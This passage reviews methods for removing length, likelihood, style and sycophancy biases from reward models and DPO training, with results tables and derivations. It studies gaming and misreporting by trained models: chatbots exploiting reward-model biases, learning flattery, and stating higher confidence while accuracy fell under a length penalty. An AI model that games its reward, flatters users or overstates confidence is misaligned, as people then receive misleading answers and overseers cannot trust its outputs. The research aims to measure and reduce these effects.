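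ODIN, a 2024 method, trains a reward model with two outputs whose sum must predict the raters' choices. One output is trained to correlate with length and the other is trained not to, and the developer then discards the length output. The remaining score has almost no correlation with length, even though some prompts need long answers. When Bu and colleagues re-tested balancing and the two-output design in 2025, errors more than doubled on prompts where raters preferred the longer response. Their own version keeps the length output and learns how much it should count for each prompt. An AI judge preferred a chatbot trained with this version to an uncorrected one in 37% of comparisons, and preferred the uncorrected one in 28%.

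Training penalties can target biases other than length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) planted flattering phrases in 40% of the training pairs, more often in the preferred response. A reward model trained with the paper's penalty relied on the phrases less than an ordinary one.

Post-hoc reward calibration, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025, changes only the finished scores. For each response, it takes the third of all responses closest in length and fits a line that predicts reward from length, giving the nearest ones the most weight. It then subtracts the predicted reward. When Lamparth and colleagues applied this to five reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all the open-ended responses fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model only ever has to choose between responses to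 the same prompt, and there the results were quite different:

| Reward model | Open-ended, before | Open-ended, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.30 | +0.02 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | +0.03 | +0.15 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.02 | +0.11 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | −0.01 | +0.13 |
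| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | −0.02 | +0.07 |

A likely reason is that the fitted line mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers. If hard maths problems have long solutions and low scores, the line slopes downwards, and subtracting it unfairly raises the score of the longer of two solutions to the same problem relative to the shorter one. The Allen Institute model's accuracy at picking a correct maths solution fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. A correction for likelihood would have the same flaw unless the researcher estimated $\alpha$ within prompts, as the HelpSteer regression does.

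Length-normalised DPO changes the training of the chatbot. DPO's implicit reward adds up a log-ratio for every token. If training has raised each token's log-probability by 0.02, a 200-token response has a total of 4 and a 50-token response has a total of 1, although the change per token is the same. SimPO, one of the best-known alternatives, divides by length and drops the reference model, so the reward for a response of $m$ tokens is

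$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{m}\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

SimPO's reward is the per-token log-likelihood under the model in training, multiplied by $\beta$. Unlike in ordinary DPO, a response therefore earns more reward if it was already probable before training. The labels still decide which response training favours, so SimPO doesn't automatically create a preference for likely text, but it does put likelihood into the reward in order to remove the effect of length.

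### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias redirects optimisation to other features that the reward model also overvalues. They call this reward bias substitution. To demonstrate it, they trained a small Llama 3.2 model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens.

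| | No penalty | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on trivia | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Without the penalty, trivia accuracy was the same as before training, so the penalty caused the drop. The researchers think this happened because hedges make answers longer and reward models already score them lower, so a model trained to be brief learns to sound sure.

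The experiment is better evidence of a harmful side effect than of that explanation. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of the extra 19 points came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. The researchers didn't test whether the trained model earned more reward for confidence or refused more questions. The length penalty was also severe. It gave a response an eight-point advantage for being 100 tokens shorter, which means winning 99.97% of the time on the Bradley–Terry scale, so the shorter response would beat almost any better one. The study used one reward model and one starting chatbot, with four runs per setting, and the 95% interval for the 41% runs from 29% to 52%.

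### When does a correction move another feature?

Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible outcomes of training on the corrected reward by how true quality and the other unwanted features change.

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Other unwanted features change |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral substitution |
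| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They add a further class, audit-distribution sensitivity, for corrections whose outcome depends on the data used to fit them.

They also prove that no benchmark of fixed responses can reliably separate success from contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if it includes every response's true quality. Their proof uses a simple case. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weight $c_i$ on feature $i$, and the features follow a joint normal distribution in the reference model's responses. By the formula for $\pi^*$, removing feature $i$ from the reward changes the trained model's average of any feature $j$ by

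$$-\frac{c_i}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(i,j)$$

where the covariance measures how the two features vary together in the reference model's writing. Two reference models with different covariances can therefore give opposite results with the same reward model and the same benchmark score. The proof doesn't apply if the benchmark's responses come from the reference model itself and $\beta$ is known, because a researcher can then reweight them to predict the outcome.

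The formula also shows when removing one bias strengthens another. If the reward model favours long answers, removing that bias makes answers more confident only if longer answers tend to be less confident. This happens even though the reward for confidence stays the same. In the proof's example of harmful substitution, the second unwanted feature decreases along with length. The classes count any change as substitution, so the label doesn't always mean that another bias got stronger.

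A length penalty might increase flattery, because some evidence suggests that flattering responses tend to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight chatbots to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the chatbot and the post. In the Llama experiment, however, the rate at which the model gave in to pushback didn't change significantly.

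None of the 30 corrections in the review has enough evidence to count as a successful mitigation. Five lowered quality in at least one setting, including two that failed only in the researchers' own re-tests. One of these was the method from Fein and colleagues, which still improved the choices of four of the five reward models. Twelve raised quality but lacked measurements of enough other features, and the remaining thirteen were unclear. This is a serious gap in testing, but it doesn't show that most corrections fail. The standard is very strict, because features of text are nearly always correlated and some other feature will usually move a little. It is more practical to use the corrected reward for training or for selecting responses, starting from at least two different chatbots, and report quality, length, confidence and flattery.

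### Choosing corrections for each dataset

BiasReducer, which Liu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, corrects several biases without retraining the reward model. It covers seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

The first step is to find how the reward model represents each feature. Liu and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that compresses the model's internal numbers $h$ into a few active values and then reconstructs them. They tie one of these values to each feature using measured differences between responses, such as word counts, and, for most features, rewrites that add or remove the feature.

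The second step is to compute an edit for each feature. If $C$ is the covariance between $h$ and the feature's value, the edit changes the weights $w$ that produce the score to

$$w'=w-\lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

The covariance between the score and the feature is $w\cdot C$, and the edit multiplies it by $1-\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ would therefore remove all of the covariance, including any part that exists because the feature correlates with quality. To limit the damage, Liu and colleagues choose the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most without reducing accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a fixed amount.

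Finally, BiasReducer picks edits for a new dataset. It ranks the features by how strongly they vary with the reward in that dataset and by how much each edit would change the scores, then applies the edit for the top feature or combines several edits. It doesn't need data on which responses people preferred. With 100 examples per dataset, it made the same selection as with the full data 89% of the time.

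The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, for five reward models. The retraining method, RRM, adds new pairs built from existing preference data.

| Benchmark | Original | Retrained | One edit | Several edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard part | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Chatbot Arena pairs where people chose the shorter answer | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

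The gains are large, but these benchmarks focus on cases where a surface feature points to the wrong answer, so a method that overcorrected could also do well on them. On the hard chat questions in RM-Bench, average accuracy rose from 26% to 45%, which is still worse than guessing.

The tests on trained chatbots are more reassuring. Training with the original Mistral-based reward model raised a sycophancy rating from 0.06 to 0.08 for Qwen3 4B and from 0.06 to 0.11 for a small Llama model. With the edited reward model, the ratings fell to 0.04 and 0.03, and unnecessary verbosity was also lower than with the original. So editing the reward model can reduce two biases together without an obvious loss of quality, at least in small models. The tests didn't measure confidence, which rose in the length-penalty experiment.

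Other evidence supports this. When Bharadwaj and colleagues combined their edited training pairs for length, jargon and vagueness, the reward models' preferences for all three moved closer to people's, though the models' RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%.

### Cancelling style without listing its features

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, try to cancel style differences as a whole. They trained Llama 3 8B on text about a set of stories, then used DPO to help it answer questions about them. The preferred response was a reference answer and the rejected one was the model's own. But about two-thirds of the model's answers were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style, so standard DPO taught the model to avoid correct answers because of how they were worded.

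One solution is to have an AI judge check the model's answer in each pair. If the answer is wrong, the pair stays as it is. If it is right, the labels are swapped and the pair gets a weight of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of pairs with a wrong answer. With two wrong answers and three right ones, the weight is 2/3. The two ordinary pairs then favour the reference style with a total weight of 2, and the three swapped pairs count against it with the same total weight, so only the factual difference remains.

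Before DPO, the model answered 56.2% of multiple-choice questions correctly. Standard DPO reached 56.5% at best, and SamPO, which corrects for length by comparing equal numbers of tokens, reached 57.3%. The new method reached 59.2%, or 58.6% on average over three runs, but only 55.8% without the swapped pairs. On questions about facts that change over time, the new method raised accuracy from 88.5% to 98.2%, while standard DPO lowered it to 73.8%.

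Both corrections had side effects. SamPO's answers shrank to two words, such as "Answer: B." The new method's best version repeated itself up to the length limit in 2.8% of answers, and this rose to 14% by the end of training. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training and if the style gap is the same in both groups of pairs.

This design could also reduce a likelihood effect. As in SPIN, the rejected answers are the model's own samples, so standard DPO would probably push against predictable text. Swapping labels would cancel that push if right and wrong answers were equally predictable on average. Yamamoto and Kawahara didn't measure this.

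### A judge that liked short answers

A case from November 2026 shows why balanced data may not be enough. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) tried to make a small Chinese model write less like a machine. An AI judge compared pairs of short essays, and its choices became DPO training pairs. The judge chose the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs on which its verdict was consistent.

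With 89 training pairs, the results looked excellent, and the judge preferred the trained model's essays in 83% of held-out comparisons, with ties counted as half. With 240 pairs, the median essay collapsed to 75 characters, although the prompt asked for about 300 and the original model wrote 237. Qian reports that balancing length across the whole dataset didn't help. Even when the two essays in every pair were within 30 characters of each other, the trained model wrote much shorter essays than before. (The paper gives the median as 170 characters in one place and 121 in another.)

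Qian explains this last result by saying that a conversational style tends to be brief. That fits the covariance formula. If the model's own conversational essays are shorter than its other essays, rewarding a conversational style shortens its essays, even if the training pairs contain no difference in length.

The repair added a term to the loss that raises the preferred essay's per-token log-likelihood. With a weight of 0.3, the term restored much of the length but undid the improvement in style. With a weight of 0.1, it preserved that improvement, and the judge preferred the new essays 77% of the time. The evidence comes from one tiny model, one judge and eight held-out prompts, but the collapse was too large to be a measurement error.

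### Subtracting likelihood from the reward

The obvious correction for likelihood is to estimate $\alpha$ and subtract $\alpha$ times the log-likelihood from every score. Even with a perfect estimate, this can appear to do harm. Suppose quality and likelihood both have a standard deviation of 1 in the reference model's responses, with a correlation of 0.5. The reward is quality plus 0.5 times likelihood, and $\beta$ is 1. By the covariance formula, training raises average quality by 1.25. If the developer removes the likelihood term, the gain falls to 1.00, because rewarding likelihood had also raised quality. But the model also stays closer to the reference. If the developer lowers $\beta$ to 0.76, the model moves as far as before and the gain rises to 1.32.

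The damage is harder to repair if the estimate is wrong. Suppose the reward measures only quality, and the apparent $\alpha$ of 0.5 arose because clear writing is more predictable. Subtracting it cuts the gain from 1.00 to 0.75. Lowering $\beta$ until the model moves as far as before raises the gain only to 0.87, because the reward now penalises part of what makes text good. The HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 could reflect a real bias towards likely text, the link between quality and predictability, or both.

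Subtracting the likelihood term also raises the scores of incoherent text. With an $\alpha$ of 0.57, Zephyr's less coherent high-temperature stories, whose per-token log-likelihood was 0.77 lower, would get a bonus of 0.44, enough to turn an even comparison into a 61% win. A reward model that heavily penalized incoherence would still reject them, but the bonus would keep growing at the same rate as text became less likely. Capping the bonus, or applying it only to text in the normal range of likelihood, would limit the problem.

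The closest published test involves AI judges. In *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored answers by their log-probability under an instruction-tuned model, minus a multiple of their log-probability under a base model, after rescaling both. This resembles the implicit reward in DPO, with an adjustable weight on the base model. Average accuracy on the LLMBar benchmark rose from 49% to 67%. Nearly all of the gain came from four sets of questions designed so that the worse answer looks better on the surface. On ordinary questions, accuracy rose only from 70.0% to 71.5%. When the weight on the base model exceeded 0.8, accuracy fell on both kinds of question, as expected if good text is often probable.

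Ohi and colleagues tried to correct judges by putting eight human-scored examples in the prompt, choosing those where the judge's errors followed likelihood most closely. Compared with eight random examples, these lowered likelihood bias on the database task from 0.17 to 0.02 for Llama 2 and from 0.38 to 0.32 for GPT-3.5. Agreement with people also improved, from 0.40 to 0.46 for Llama 2 and from 0.48 to 0.58 for GPT-3.5. On the grammar correction task, the changes were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

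A third method compares two probabilities of the same answer, so differences in writing quality can't affect the comparison. *RLPR* (2025) trains models to reason by rewarding reasoning that makes a known correct answer more probable. Some answers are easy to predict without reasoning, so the method subtracts the answer's probability without reasoning from its probability with reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. *RLPR* reports that this made training more stable. But the method needs a reference answer, so it can't score open-ended responses.

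None of these methods corrects a trained reward model. Likelihood isn't one of BiasReducer's seven features, or one of the surface features, such as paragraph breaks and exclamation marks, that *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) sets out to correct. Likelihood could be added to BiasReducer as an eighth feature if there were rewrites that changed only how predictable a response is.

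Tie training, which Moya and colleagues propose for other irrelevant features, may be better than subtraction. The developer adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in the unwanted feature and labels them at random, so that the feature stops predicting the winner. For likelihood, the renamed programs and reordered proofs suggested earlier would work as such pairs. The reward model could still learn from its other data that incoherent text is bad, whereas a fixed subtraction would partly undo that learning.
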